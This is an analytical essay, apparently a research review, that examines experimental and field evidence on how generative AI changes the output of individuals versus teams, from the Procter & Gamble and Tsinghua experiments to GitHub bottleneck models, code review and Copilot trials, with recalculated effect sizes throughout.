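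The four conditions together explain 31.7 percent of the variance in length but only 2.3 percent in quality, partly because a chatbot produces long answers with little effort from the user, and many participants kept them. In a substantial share of the proposals, more than three quarters of the sentences came nearly word for word from the AI. Expert ratings depend on many things that AI didn't change, including how hard the problem was, what the participants knew and what the raters liked. Among people without AI, longer proposals scored no better than shorter ones. The 31.7 percent is therefore a good measure of how much AI changed the documents, but not of how much it improved them.

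The result also depends on which of the experts' ratings is used. Their scores for novelty, impact and business potential followed much the same pattern as their scores for quality, but their feasibility scores did not differ significantly.

Individuals and pairs also look alike in how long they took. An earlier draft of *The Cybernetic Teammate*, from April 2025 with 776 participants, compared every condition with people working alone without AI. Individuals with AI spent 16.4 percent less time on the task and pairs with AI spent 12.7 percent less, while pairs without AI took about as long as individuals without it.

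Those times make the practical case for replacing a colleague with AI look strong. A pair uses two people's time, so one person with AI needed about 42 percent of the working hours of a pair without AI (calculated). Proposals from individuals with AI also scored at least as well on average.

### The case for substitution

Companies put R&D and commercial staff together because a new product has to work and sell, and few people know enough about both. A chemist working alone, for example, may propose something that nobody would buy. She could ask a chatbot the questions she would normally ask a marketer, and a marketer could ask it whether a product idea can be made. Language models are trained on text about both fields, so they can often give a usable answer.

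On this account, AI gives an individual help that anyone could use, such as drafting and coming up with ideas, and also supplies knowledge that the person lacks. A pair benefits from the drafting and ideas too, but already has most of the knowledge. The pair's smaller gain is then weak evidence about how good the AI is, because pairs without AI started from a higher level. With AI, individuals and pairs reached almost the same level (0.373 and 0.392).

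The researchers roughly divide the individual gain of 0.37 into two parts. They assume that the gain in pairs, about 0.15, measures AI's general help, which makes up 40 percent of the individual gain. They attribute the other 60 percent to AI doing what a human teammate would have done. They call this split indicative rather than definitive.

Their most direct evidence comes from the content of the proposals, which the experts rated from 1 (commercial) to 7 (technical). Without AI, R&D staff working alone tended to write technical proposals and commercial staff tended to write commercial ones. This difference largely disappeared with AI. Pairs' proposals clustered at the technical and commercial ends without AI, perhaps because one partner dominated, but more of them fell in the middle with it.

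The researchers also compared people whose main job includes developing new products with people who do it only occasionally. They counted a pair as experienced if at least one member was. The gains, in standard deviations, were as follows:

| | Experienced | Inexperienced |
|---|---|---|
| Gain from working in a pair, without AI | 0.309 | 0.023 |
| Gain from AI for one person | 0.433 | 0.324 |
| Gain from AI for a pair (calculated) | 0.088 | 0.307 |

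These results are close to what we would expect if AI stands in for a teammate. When neither partner had much experience, working together added almost nothing, and AI helped the pair about as much as it helped an individual. Working together helped when the pair included an experienced person, and AI then added little more. Inexperienced people working alone with AI scored almost the same as experienced pairs without it (0.315 and 0.319, both calculated).

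### Problems with the explanation

The comparison by experience is less convincing than it looks. If AI supplies missing experience, inexperienced people should do worse than experienced ones when working alone without AI, and should gain more from using it. But they scored only 0.02 standard deviations lower, and they gained less from AI. The groups are also small, and the gain of 0.307 for inexperienced pairs has a margin of error of about half a standard deviation either way (calculated), so the pattern in the table could be due to chance.

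Quality ratings did not depend significantly on how technical a proposal was. The researchers take this as reassurance that AI did not lower quality by making proposals broader, but it also means that balancing technical and commercial ideas did not by itself earn a higher score. AI may have given the marketers a chemist's perspective but improved their proposals for some other reason, such as better ideas from the start.

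The 60 percent share is only an upper limit on substitution, because it includes everything that could make AI less useful to a pair, including factors unrelated to expertise. For example, the partners had to agree on what to ask, and they were using a chat tool not designed for groups.

AI didn't do everything a colleague does. Pairs without AI were the best at recognising their own best idea, choosing the highest-rated of their five about half the time, compared with about 37 percent for participants with AI and 20 percent for picking at random. The researchers suggest that a chatbot tends to approve of whatever the user proposes, whereas a colleague will object. Using AI still gave better results on average, because it improved all the ideas by enough to outweigh the poorer choices. But a pair that starts using AI may lose some of its advantage in choosing ideas, which would be another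 reason for its smaller gain.

AI and a human colleague also seem to work well together when only the best proposals count. About 15 percent of pairs with AI reached the top tenth, compared with 7.7 percent of individuals with AI (p = 0.061). AI increased the share reaching the top tenth by 5.5 percentage points for pairs and 1.9 for individuals, whereas it raised average quality more for individuals. Neither increase in the share is distinguishable from zero, so the reversal is a reason for caution about the average rather than a finding in its own right. The top proposals still matter to a company like Procter & Gamble, which cares more about finding a few excellent products than about improving the typical proposal.

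The researchers also asked participants about their enthusiasm, energy and excitement before and after the task. Compared with individuals without AI, the change in these feelings was 0.269 standard deviations more positive for pairs without AI, 0.457 for individuals with AI and 0.635 for pairs with AI. The chatbot may have made working alone more enjoyable, but people with both a colleague and a chatbot reported the largest improvement. These reactions to a single day with a fairly new tool provide little evidence of what working without colleagues for a year would be like.

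Finally, every participant with AI used the same AI, whereas human colleagues differ from one another. The AI-assisted proposals were more similar in meaning to each other than the other proposals were. Rating proposals one at a time can't reveal this similarity, but a company that collects hundreds of them might notice it.

Procter & Gamble also had an interest in the results. It gave money to Harvard Business School during the study, and several of its employees co-wrote the paper. The researchers registered their main questions in advance and kept the raters blind, which limits how much that interest could have affected the quality scores. It is harder to judge whether the results apply to established teams, since these pairs were strangers who worked together for a day.

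### Larger teams

If AI helps people less when they have colleagues, teams of three to five should gain even less from it than pairs. *Generative AI Enhances Team Performance and Reduces Need for Traditional Teams* (Li, Zhou and Mikel-Hong, 2024) tested teams of this size in a laboratory at Tsinghua University in Beijing. The study randomly assigned 435 professionals and students to 122 teams. No AI was available to 42 teams, 41 each had one shared ChatGPT account running GPT-4, and 39 had an account for every member. Each team wrote a series of articles about careers for students and a digital strategy for a traditional retail chain. Six people who didn't know which teams had AI rated each piece of work from 1 to 10.

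Teams with AI scored higher on overall quality, averaging 5.99 with one account and 5.97 with several, compared with 5.59 for teams without AI. After adjusting for team characteristics such as age, size and IQ, Li and colleagues report an effect of 0.417, with a standard error of 0.148.

The 0.417 for the Tsinghua teams is in points on the rating scale, while the 0.147 for pairs at Procter & Gamble is in standard deviations, so the two cannot be compared directly. The published means and standard deviations give a d of about 0.41 for the Tsinghua teams (calculated). This is close to 0.417 only because the standard deviation of the ratings is close to one point.

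The regression that includes AI has an R² of 0.087, but team characteristics and the difference between the two tasks account for 0.050 of that. AI adds the remaining 0.037, or 3.7 percent of the variance in overall quality, compared with 2.5 percent for novelty and 1.4 percent for usefulness. Converting the d of 0.41 gives 3.6 percent, which is close to the published increase in R² for overall quality.

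The estimate has two weaknesses. Each team appears twice in the data, once for each task, and the paper doesn't mention any adjustment for this. In the worst case, where a team's second score adds no new information, the effect would be about 2.0 standard errors from zero instead of 2.8 (calculated). Most of the gain also came from one task, where AI raised scores by about 0.6 points, compared with 0.2 on the other (calculated).

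Still, these teams gained about as much from AI as individuals did at Procter & Gamble, and nearly three times as much as the pairs there. Li and colleagues nevertheless describe their effect as small for a team study, contrasting their 2 to 4 percent of variance with 20 to 60 percent in earlier studies of individuals. One of those studies is the BCG experiment, where the work was unusually uniform. The Tsinghua teams' 3.7 percent isn't small compared with the 3.4 percent for individuals at Procter & Gamble.

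The substitution view can accommodate this result if AI's effect depends on the expertise a team lacks rather than its size. The Procter & Gamble pairs combined the two kinds of specialist that the company considers essential for the task. The Tsinghua teams were random groups with an average age of about 26, and a given team may have had no member who knew much about retail strategy. AI would then have supplied knowledge that no teammate had. But an explanation that fits both small and large team effects is of little use unless researchers measure what each team lacks before it gets AI, and Li and colleagues didn't measure knowledge of the tasks.

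Giving every team member an AI account had no detectable benefit on average over giving the team one account. The difference was −0.020 points, with a standard error of 0.138, so a gain or loss of a quarter of a point is still possible. Teams with several accounts were more likely to do either very well or very badly. Among these teams, the better ones tended to have one or two people writing most of the prompts, though this is only a correlation. Larger teams, and teams whose members knew each other, seemed to benefit more from the extra accounts.

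*Why unequal AI access enhances team productivity* (2025) found that pairs can do worse when both partners have AI than when only one does. Sixty pairs of students at a Chinese university wrote two press releases, the first without AI. For the second, pairs were randomly assigned to have a chatbot available to one partner or both. Marketing professionals rated the pairs with one user 5.65 out of 7 on average, compared with 5.25 for the pairs with two. The pairs with one user also finished in 10 minutes instead of 15. A possible reason is that partners who both had AI made more similar contributions to the discussion.

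Every pair in this experiment first wrote a press release about an electric bicycle without AI, then wrote one about a pair of smart glasses with AI. Time fell from 30 minutes to between 10 and 15, and the regression that includes AI access has an adjusted R² of 0.170 for quality and 0.644 for time. These are among the largest figures for any team experiment, but they are hard to attribute to AI, because the product had changed and the pairs had already practised the format and working together. Only the comparison between pairs with one AI user and pairs with two avoids this problem.

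Li and colleagues also tested whether one person with AI could replace a whole team. They recruited another 139 people to do the same two tasks alone with ChatGPT. These people averaged 5.22, below the 5.59 of teams without AI, but finished much faster. After a statistical adjustment for time spent, the remaining gap of 0.15 points was small enough to be due to chance, and Li and colleagues write in the abstract that individuals with AI "matched the performance of conventional teams". That conclusion is too generous because the participants chose how long to work. Those who worked longer may also have been more careful or more motivated, so the adjustment doesn't show how well the others would have done with more time.

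These individuals' scores are also hard to compare with the teams' scores, because Li and colleagues recruited the individuals for a separate experiment with its own raters. Nobody worked alone without AI, so the study can't measure how much AI helped an individual. If the results are taken at face value, one person with AI could match two specialists at Procter & Gamble but not three to five people at Tsinghua.

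### Replacing a colleague with an AI agent

Ju and Aral (2026), in *Collaborating with AI Agents*, tested substitution more literally than the experiments so far, which added AI to an existing person or team. They gave some people an AI partner in place of a human one. In October 2024 they recruited 2,234 people online in the United States to make advertisements for a think tank's annual report, and randomly assigned each to work with another participant or with an AI agent based on GPT-4o. Both kinds of partner could send messages, edit the text, and choose or generate images in a shared workspace. The researchers didn't tell participants which kind of partner they had until the end, but nearly 95 percent of those with an AI partner guessed correctly. Teams had 40 minutes to make as many ads as they could, with prizes for quantity and quality.

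The participants made 11,024 ads. Ju and Aral's main result is that people with an AI partner made 50 percent more ads each than people with a human partner, an average of 5.78 compared with 3.85.

The comparison looks very different for each team. A team with an AI partner contains one worker, so it also made 5.78 ads. In the human teams, 976 people made 3.85 ads each, which is about 3,758 ads. Dividing these among 493 teams gives 7.62 ads per team. The paper's appendix has the same figure, 7.623, and reports that teams with an AI partner made 1.847 fewer. (The published counts of people and teams are slightly inconsistent, since 493 full pairs would contain 986 people, but the effect on the result is negligible.)

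| | With a human partner | With an AI partner | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ads per worker | 3.85 | 5.78 | +50% |
| Ads per team | 7.62 | 5.78 | −24% |

Both percentages are correct. An employer deciding whether to pair a fixed number of workers with each other or with AI should look at ads per worker. A manager thinking of replacing one member of a two-person team with AI should look at ads per team, and should expect the remaining person and the AI to produce about a quarter fewer ads than the two people did.

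Converting the results to variance explained hides the fact that the effects for workers and teams have opposite signs, because R² has no sign. Calculated from the standard errors, d is about 0.40 for ads per worker and about −0.33 for ads per team. If half the sample has an AI partner, these effects explain 3.9 percent of the variance in ads per worker and 2.7 percent of the variance in ads per team (also calculated).

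Neither comparison measures what AI contributed, because no one in the experiment worked without a partner. If a person alone would have made 3.85 ads in 40 minutes, the AI partner added nearly two ads, about half of what a second human added. But a person alone might have been faster than a person in a human team, because working with a stranger takes time and both partners had to confirm each ad before submitting it. If a person alone would have made 5.78 ads, the AI partner added nothing. Ju and Aral acknowledge this limitation and rely on earlier studies of individuals to argue that AI is a partial substitute for a human colleague.

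The design may also have limited the AI agent's performance. The agent could not submit ads, and it was instructed to consult its partner before acting and to put the partner's engagement ahead of getting things done. The researchers also left out 83 human teams in which one partner dropped out, which probably raised the average for human teams. An AI partner never drops out, and an employer might count that as part of its value.

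As at Procter & Gamble, the AI replaced a human teammate better on some parts of the work than on others. Raters scored the ads on a scale from 1 to 7. When one partner was an AI, the text scored 0.33 points higher and the images 0.13 points lower, and raters said they were equally likely to click on either kind of ad. Ju and Aral then ran about 2,000 of the ads on the social network X, where people saw them 4.9 million times. The ads from the two kinds of team did not differ significantly in cost per click, the share of viewers who clicked, or how long those viewers then spent reading the report. The ads made with AI were also more alike.

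People treated the AI more like an assistant than a colleague. They sent it 62 percent more messages than people sent to a human partner, but a smaller share of these were social or emotional. They made 62 percent fewer edits to the text themselves and left 58 percent of the text work to the AI, compared with an average of 50 percent, by definition, when both partners were people. Those who left more to the AI ended up with better text but not better images. They also submitted fewer ads, perhaps because they were less engaged. People chose how much to delegate, so these patterns don't establish the effect of delegation itself.

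## The view that team production absorbs individual gains

Teams might also gain less from AI because finished work takes several steps and AI speeds up only some of them. A new software feature needs someone to decide what to build, write the code, test it, review it and release it. If AI mostly speeds up the writing, unreviewed code piles up. Each programmer then appears to produce far more, while the team finishes only a little more. Economists call this the weak-link hypothesis, because the slowest step limits the result. Unlike the view that AI stands in for a teammate, this hypothesis allows AI to be just as useful to someone in a team as to someone working alone, with the gain lost in later steps.

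### The arithmetic of a bottleneck

Suppose AI makes a share s of the work k times as fast and leaves the rest unchanged. The total time falls from 1 to

(1 − s) + s/k

If writing takes 30 percent of the time a job requires and AI doubles the writing speed, the whole job takes 15 percent less time. A worker who spends the saved time on more of the same work produces 1/0.85 times as much, a gain of about 18 percent. If an experiment timed only the writing, the measured gain would be 100 percent.

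Better AI wouldn't help much more. Writing takes a share s of the job's time, here 30 percent. Even if it took no time, the job would still take 70 percent as long as before, so output could rise by at most 1/(1 − s) − 1, or 43 percent.

This calculation applies equally to a freelancer who does every step herself, but a team can lose more of the gain than she does. In a company where three people write code, seven do everything else, and all ten are fully busy, doubling the coders' speed adds nothing to finished output because the other seven can't handle any more work. The freelancer gains 18 percent because she can spend the time she saves on testing and releasing. The company can match her only by moving the equivalent of about 1.2 of its three coders to the other steps. A team is therefore worse off than a freelancer only to the extent that its members can't take over each other's work.

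### From lines of code to releases

Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, tested the weak-link hypothesis on more than 100,000 developers who use GitHub, a website that hosts software projects. Developers save related lines of code together as a commit, and submit one or more commits as a pull request. From time to time, a project publishes a release, a numbered version for its users.

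The study covers three generations of tools. Autocomplete, here the 2022 version of GitHub Copilot, suggests code as a developer types. Supervised agents, such as Claude Code, write and edit code while the developer watches. Autonomous agents, such as OpenAI's Codex, work on a task alone and then submit a pull request.

Developers chose whether to adopt these tools. For autocomplete and supervised agents, the researchers matched each adopter with a similarly active developer who never adopted any of them, and used that developer's record from exactly one year earlier because many people who seem not to use AI may be using it privately. The two groups followed similar trends before adoption. There was no comparison group for autonomous agents, so the researchers expressed the agent's output as a percentage of the developer's previous output.

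These are the effects 21 to 30 weeks after adoption. The last row is for Docker, a programming tool without AI, which the researchers included as a check.

| | Lines of code | Commits | Pull requests | Projects worked on | Releases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autocomplete | +228% | +36% | +11% | +14% | +10% |
| Supervised agents | +741% | +109% | +65% | +26% | +20% |
| Autonomous agents | +658% | +34% | +72% | +14% | |
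| Docker | +183% | +23% | +22% | +4% | +12% |

The three AI rows add up to the study's headline figures for a developer who adopts everything: about 180 percent more commits, 50 percent more projects and 30 percent more releases. The figures for commits and releases aren't fully comparable, because the researchers couldn't measure what autonomous agents add to releases. Without those agents, the gain in commits is about 145 percent (calculated), still far larger than the 30 percent gain in releases.

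Developers often take up a new tool when they are about to do a lot of work, so some of the increase may have nothing to do with the tool. In the Docker row, adopters had 12 percent more releases, about the same as adopters of autocomplete. Docker may well make developers more productive, so the researchers treat its effects as an upper limit on this bias. If the bias were close to that limit, little of the gain in releases would be left. Docker's effects also shrink between lines of code and releases, though the drop from commits to releases is less steep than it is for supervised agents.

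Releases are also an imperfect measure of finished work. The study counts how many of a developer's recent projects published a release in a given week, regardless of who was responsible for it. One person's AI use can hardly change the release schedule of a project with fifty contributors. Releases also vary in size, so a project that publishes once a month might put twice as many features into each version without changing the count. And the release estimates cover only developers whose projects had published a release shortly before adoption. For autocomplete, they cover 3,522 developers, compared with 14,026 in the estimates for commits.

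The percentages are averages over developers, so going from one commit a week to two counts as much as going from 100 to 200. The busiest developers gained far less. With supervised agents, commits rose by only 12 percent among the tenth of developers who had been committing the most. Among the tenth with the most releases, releases didn't rise at all. The gain in total output is therefore likely to be much smaller than the table suggests.

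AI also explains very little of the variance in output between these developers. Adopters of autocomplete had been making an average of 17.8 commits a week, with a standard deviation of 50.4. The tool added about 3.5 commits a week, a d of 0.07. If half the sample has the tool, it explains about 0.1 percent of the variance (the d and the percentage are both calculated). The true share is probably somewhat higher, because the researchers capped extreme values when estimating the effect but apparently not when calculating the standard deviation.

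### The weak-link model

To interpret the shrinking effects, Demirer and colleagues model software production as a chain. Each step combines the output of the step before it with new human effort, such as checking that the code works or deciding which changes belong together. If AI multiplies the output of one step by A while human effort at the next step stays the same, the next step's output is multiplied by

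[θA^ρ + (1 − θ)]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

Here θ (theta) is the weight of the earlier step, so for small changes, 1 percent more input from that step raises output by θ percent. σ (sigma) is the *elasticity of substitution*, which measures how easily more of one input can make up for a shortage of the other. When σ is zero, the inputs combine in fixed proportions, just as extra car bodies are useless without more engines. When σ is above 1, enough code could make up for any shortage of human effort.

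A θ of 0.75 and a σ of 0.25 best fit the autocomplete results, so ρ is −3. If AI doubles the output of one step, the next step's output rises by a factor of (0.75/8 + 0.25)^(−1/3), or 1.43. This drop in the gain, from 100 percent to 43 percent, is the largest. Applying the formula repeatedly gives gains of 25, 17 and 11 percent at the following three steps (calculated).

With σ below 1, the gain has a ceiling however much code AI produces. The ceiling in the simpler arithmetic, 1/(1 − s), is the special case in which σ is 0.5 and θ equals s. With the fitted values, unlimited code would raise releases, which come five steps later, by only about 9.5 percent (calculated). Autocomplete's measured effect of 10 percent is already at that ceiling. On this model, even faster code-writing would therefore add almost nothing, and the 20 percent gain from supervised agents must come from help with later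 steps. The researchers reach a similar conclusion because, when they assume that these agents help only with writing code, the model predicts much smaller gains in files, commits and pull requests than they observed.

The model is a useful description but isn't strong evidence of a bottleneck. It estimates two numbers from five results for a single tool and assumes that every step works the same way. The researchers call it highly stylised and treat the estimates as suggestive. It also counts the whole increase in lines of code as a real gain, although AI may write longer code for the same purpose. This is less of a concern with autocomplete, where the developer accepts or rejects each suggestion. If the real gain was smaller than 228 percent, less of it was lost later and the estimated bottleneck is too severe.

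A more basic problem is that the model holds human effort at each step constant. The freelancer in the earlier example reduced the bottleneck by moving her time from writing to testing, which the model doesn't allow.

### How much of the loss is about teams

These results are all for individual developers. They show that AI raises early-stage output more than late-stage output, not that it helps individuals more than teams. Demirer and colleagues don't separate projects with one developer from projects with many, so their study can't directly show how much of the loss comes from working with others.

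The table allows a rough estimate of how much of the gain is lost in the developer's own work. A developer normally opens a pull request before colleagues review the change, so losses up to that point mostly arise in that work. With autocomplete, the gain falls from 36 percent for commits to 11 percent for pull requests and 10 percent for releases, so about 97 percent of the drop comes before the pull request. With supervised agents, about half of it does (both shares are calculated from differences in percentage points). Starting from lines of code instead of commits raises the share for agents to 94 percent, but lines of code are the easiest measure to inflate.

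Colleagues can therefore account for at most about half of the loss after commits, and probably less. Someone working alone also has to decide when a version is ready, write the release notes and fix whatever breaks. The estimate isn't exact, since teams often discuss a task before anyone writes code, and people working alone often skip pull requests.

Some of the loss comes after the team has finished. The number of new iPhone apps rose from 30,000 to 50,000 a month in 2023 and 2024 to about 100,000 in April 2026. Yet the total number of ratings that new apps received in their first three months, a rough measure of use, stayed about the same. Either the extra apps were not very good or people had no more attention to give them, and the data aren't enough to tell which.

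A bottleneck does not easily explain the smaller gain for pairs at Procter & Gamble either, because individuals and pairs did the same one-day task and neither had to wait for anyone else to review or release the result.

### Code review at one company

A team bottleneck should be easiest to see in code review, because review usually needs a second person. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) uses data on 802 developers at a mid-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer announced that engineers should use AI to double their merged pull requests within a year.

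The company reached its target. The average developer's monthly pull requests rose from 21.2 in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, a 2.09-fold increase. He et al. attribute about a 1.46-fold increase to developers' own adoption and use of AI. The rest reached everyone at about the same time and may or may not be due to AI.

Even the 1.46 is uncertain, because developers chose when to start using AI and how much to use it. A simpler estimate, which treats adoption as a single jump, puts the gain at 42 percent. Two methods designed for staggered adoption put it at 14 and 18 percent, and neither result is clearly distinguishable from zero. (The researchers think these methods understate an effect that grows with use.)

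More people were also submitting code, so the total number of pull requests rose 3.1 times. The number of reviewers rose only 1.5 times, and each had to handle about twice as many. If review had been a rigid bottleneck, most of the new code would have been stuck waiting. Instead, the company changed how it reviewed code:

| Share of pull requests | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewed by at least one person | 89% | 68% |
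| Reviewed by an AI tool | about 19% | about 84% |
| With a written comment from a human reviewer | about 39% | about 21% |

People approved about half of all pull requests without any comment, both before and after the change. The number of pull requests tripled, so the number approved this way roughly tripled too.

The individual gains did show up in the company's total merged code, which counts against a strict version of the bottleneck argument. But this was partly because the company had people check less of the code, and whether that was a real gain depends on what the checks used to catch. The share of changes that developers later reversed did not rise, and AI-written changes were followed by fixes no more often than by new features. These short-term measures can miss hidden defects or code that becomes harder to maintain. He and colleagues take them as evidence against a sudden drop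 in quality, but not as proof that quality held up.

There were still signs of congestion in code review. Changes labelled as AI-written took about 20 percent longer to get from the first human review to merging than unlabelled changes of similar size by the same developer in the same month. They drew slightly more comments but no more rounds of revision, so the delay probably reflects busy reviewers more than bad code.

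### Habits that depend on colleagues

Outside software, the best evidence comes from a trial of Microsoft 365 Copilot, an AI assistant built into Microsoft's email, document and meeting programs. *Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI* (Dillon, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) tracked 7,137 workers at 66 large firms between September 2023 and October 2024. Half of them, chosen at random, had access for six months.

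Being offered Copilot cut the time people spent on email by 1.3 hours a week, from an average of 11.7. Those who used it in at least half of the weeks saved an estimated 3.6 hours, or 31 percent. There was some evidence that users finished documents 5 to 25 percent faster. Time in meetings did not change, even though workers used Copilot more often in video meetings than in email or documents.

The researchers' explanation is that people can change how they handle their own email, but can't shorten a meeting or hand over a responsibility without their colleagues' agreement. This fits the idea that individual gains are limited when they depend on other people. But the trial measured how workers spent their time, not how much they or their teams achieved. The number of documents workers wrote did not rise significantly, so it isn't clear how they used the hours they saved on email. Three of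 the four researchers worked for Microsoft.

The trial was also a weak test of what a team can do with AI. Each firm could buy only 300 licences, and the median worker had one close colleague with access, about 12 percent of the team. A team is unlikely to redesign its meetings around a tool that so few members can use. Dillon and colleagues found few differences for workers who had more colleagues with access, which suggests that access alone isn't enough. They think larger changes need time and effort from the whole organisation. A trial that gave Copilot to entire teams would be a better test.

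### Time saved that doesn't become output

People may not use the time they save to do more work, although the bottleneck arithmetic assumes that they do. Suh and Oh (2026), in *Generative AI and the Reallocation of Time*, surveyed a representative sample of 5,512 South Korean workers in May and June 2025. Those who had used generative AI at work in the previous week reported that it reduced their working time by 3.8 percent on average. About half reported little or no saving.

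The survey also asked people to rate their current output, taking their output before AI as 100. The correlation between time saved and the change in output was 0.008, so differences in time saved explain less than 0.01 percent of the variation in output changes (calculated by squaring the correlation). Suh and Oh conclude that workers took most of the gain as leisure during the working day. Many salaried workers have a fixed amount to do and gain little by asking for more when they finish early.

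This explanation is plausible, but the correlation is weaker evidence for it than it seems. If AI raised everyone's output by 10 percent, regardless of how much time each person saved, the correlation would be zero even though output had risen. The correlation could also be near zero or negative if some people use AI to finish early and others use it to do more. All the answers are also workers' own estimates, and errors in those estimates would hide a modest relationship.

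Leisure does not seem to account for all of the saved time either. Its share of users' time at work rose by 1.3 percentage points, less than half of the reported saving. However, 36 percent of users reported that their output had fallen, and many of them blamed unfamiliarity with the tools.

If workers do keep the saved time for themselves, the gain disappears even without a bottleneck in the team, and it would also be missing from the output of a salaried employee who works alone. Experiments can easily miss this because they often pay people for good results or give them a fixed task to finish. Teamwork might add to the effect, since workers have little reason to write reports faster if nobody has time to read them, but the survey didn't test this.

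### Whether firms will reorganise

People who expect larger gains later reply that a bottleneck reflects how a firm currently organises its work. In the example of the ten-person company, the gain rose from zero to 18 percent when some of the writers moved to other steps. Computers are a precedent. As He and colleagues note, the large investments in information technology from the 1970s to the 1990s raised productivity only where firms also changed how they worked and trained people in new skills.

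Their own 2026 study offers some support. Output barely changed when the company announced its target, and did not nearly double until the tenth month. By then, the company had rebuilt its review process around AI tools, and managers who had written little code were contributing more. Heavy users of AI roughly tripled their output while light users gained nothing, although more productive developers may have had more reason to use AI.

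It is less clear that reorganisation caused the delay. The average gain was 32 percent three months after adoption, 27 percent after six and 41 percent after nine, so it did not rise steadily. Better tools are another possible cause. Demirer and colleagues followed a group of early Claude Code users and found that their gains rose sharply after a more capable model, Opus 4.5, came out in November 2025. They conclude that better models mattered more than experience. A study by He and colleagues found no extra gain for AI users after any of three model releases, including Opus 4.5, but its comparison is imprecise because so few developers were still working without AI.

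If better tools are the main cause, the bottleneck could ease without much effort from managers. Autocomplete helped only with writing code, but newer agents also help prepare and submit changes. Demirer and colleagues expect the gap between code written and software released to narrow as AI takes on later steps. The data in both studies end in spring 2026, so they don't cover later models.

Firms differ widely in how much they get their staff to use AI. In the Microsoft 365 trial, the share of weeks in which workers with access used Copilot ranged from 6 percent at one firm to 75 percent at another. The firm people worked for explained 25.6 percent of the variation in use, while their earlier work habits explained 11.8 percent. These figures describe use of Copilot, not output. Dillon and colleagues suspect that training and management account for much of the difference between firms, but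 they had no data on either.

The software company also had close to ideal conditions for gains from AI, with unlimited AI budgets and many recent projects. Adopting AI raised its developers' output by 44 percent in code repositories created since 2022, but by only 12 percent in older ones, and the 12 percent gain could be due to chance. A firm that mostly maintains old systems might therefore see much smaller gains even if it reorganised its review process.

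## The view that setting and outcome matter more than level

The gap between individuals and teams may mostly reflect differences in how they are studied. Studies of individuals often use a short task with clear instructions, no existing code to understand and no colleague to wait for, while studies of software teams more often use records from real projects. If AI helps more with short, self-contained tasks than with ongoing work, individuals will appear to gain more from it even if working in a team makes no difference.

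Both sides have exceptions. The customer-support agents were individuals doing their real jobs, and the teams at Tsinghua did laboratory tasks. Programming is the best test because researchers have studied it in laboratories, companies and open-source projects.

### Programmers' gains by setting

Maier and colleagues searched for studies published up to 5 December 2025 that compared programming with and without AI. From 10,115 records, they found 14 studies that measured productivity, which provided 16 estimates. They excluded studies that relied on self-rated productivity. They used only one outcome from each study and preferred counts of commits to lines of code, because AI can add lines that do little.

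The 16 estimates average a g of 0.33, with a 95 percent interval from 0.09 to 0.58. A positive g means more output or faster work. The averages differ greatly by setting:

| Setting | Estimates | Outcome measured | Average g | R² if half have AI (calculated) | Estimates at high risk of bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory | 7 | Time (7) | 0.73 | 11.8% | 7 |
| Company | 4 | Commits (2), time (1), lines of code (1) | 0.19 | 0.9% | 2 |
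| Open source | 5 | Commits (4), time (1) | 0.01 | 0.0% | 1 |

The laboratory average is well above zero, while the other two are not distinguishable from zero. But the company average has a wide 95 percent interval, about −0.3 to 0.7 when calculated from the published p-value, so programmers in companies might gain nothing or nearly as much as those in laboratories.

Maier and colleagues estimate that the variance of true effects across studies is 0.22 (a standard deviation of about 0.47). Letting each setting have its own average reduces this variance by about 36 percent, to 0.14 (calculated).

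The 36 percent is a share of the heterogeneity between studies, not of the variation in work output. If the true effect were 0.02 in every laboratory study and 0.01 in every company study, setting would account for all of the heterogeneity, but AI would explain almost none of the variation in output in either setting.

### What to expect from a new study

The interval from 0.09 to 0.58 expresses uncertainty about the average effect. A company planning its own trial needs a *prediction interval*, the range in which the true effect in a new study will probably fall. It combines the variance between studies (τ²) with the uncertainty about the average (SE, the standard error):

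g ± t × √(τ² + SE²)

The pooled effect (g) is 0.33, with a standard error of 0.13, and the variance of true effects (τ²) is 0.22. With 16 estimates, t is about 2.14, which gives a 95% prediction interval from roughly −0.7 to 1.4 (calculated).

If the new trial resembles the existing ones, AI could make its programmers much slower or much faster. The chance that the true effect is negative is about one in four (calculated). AI would explain 32 percent of the variance in output at the top of the interval, and 11 percent at the bottom, where it would make people less productive (both calculated for a sample in which half have AI). The trial's measured effect could fall outside the interval because it would also include sampling error.

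Knowing the setting in advance doesn't help much in predicting a new study's result. For a study in a company, the prediction interval is about −0.8 to 1.2 (calculated), hardly narrower than when the setting is unknown. Most of the heterogeneity remains after accounting for setting, and the four company estimates give only an imprecise average.

These intervals are rough because a variance is hard to estimate from 16 numbers. Two laboratory studies also have unusually large effects. Leaving out one study at a time gives averages between 0.24 and 0.38, and the average drops most when either of those two is removed.

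### Setting, level and outcome change together

All seven laboratory estimates measure how long individuals took to finish a task. Four of the five open-source estimates count commits, and three of the four open-source studies compare whole repositories. A repository usually holds several people's work, so these comparisons are the closest the meta-analysis comes to measuring teams. Going from the laboratory to open source therefore changes the setting, the outcome and the level at once, and any of them could explain the fall from 0.73 to 0.01.

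The participants also differ. Maier and colleagues classified everyone working in a company or on an open-source project as experienced, while the other studies had students or mixed groups. The laboratory studies may also be less reliable, because all seven of their estimates had a high risk of bias, compared with three of the nine from other settings. Across all settings, estimates with a higher risk of bias average 0.50 and the others average 0.08, although this difference could be due to chance (p = 0.089).

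Maier and colleagues tested six features of the studies, one at a time, and only setting made a significant difference. It made no significant difference whether a study compared repositories, different people, or the same people with and without AI (p = 0.51). This slightly favours setting over level, but so few studies compare repositories that the test could easily miss a real difference. Testing one feature at a time also can't separate features that nearly always occur together, and the researchers judged that they had too few studies to test several at once.

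A better approach is to hold some of these features constant. The Procter & Gamble experiment compared individuals and pairs in the same setting. AI improved the quality of individuals' proposals more than that of pairs' proposals, a difference the setting can't explain, but it lengthened both about equally. Several trials of programmers all studied individuals and measured the time they took, but in different settings.

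### Experienced developers working on their own code

The best-known of these trials comes from METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do. Developers in the trial worked on their own projects and took 19 percent more time when they could use AI. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, contrast this result with two earlier experiments. Programmers with AI took 56 percent less time to write a very basic web server in one experiment, and 21 percent less time on coding tasks inside a company in the other.

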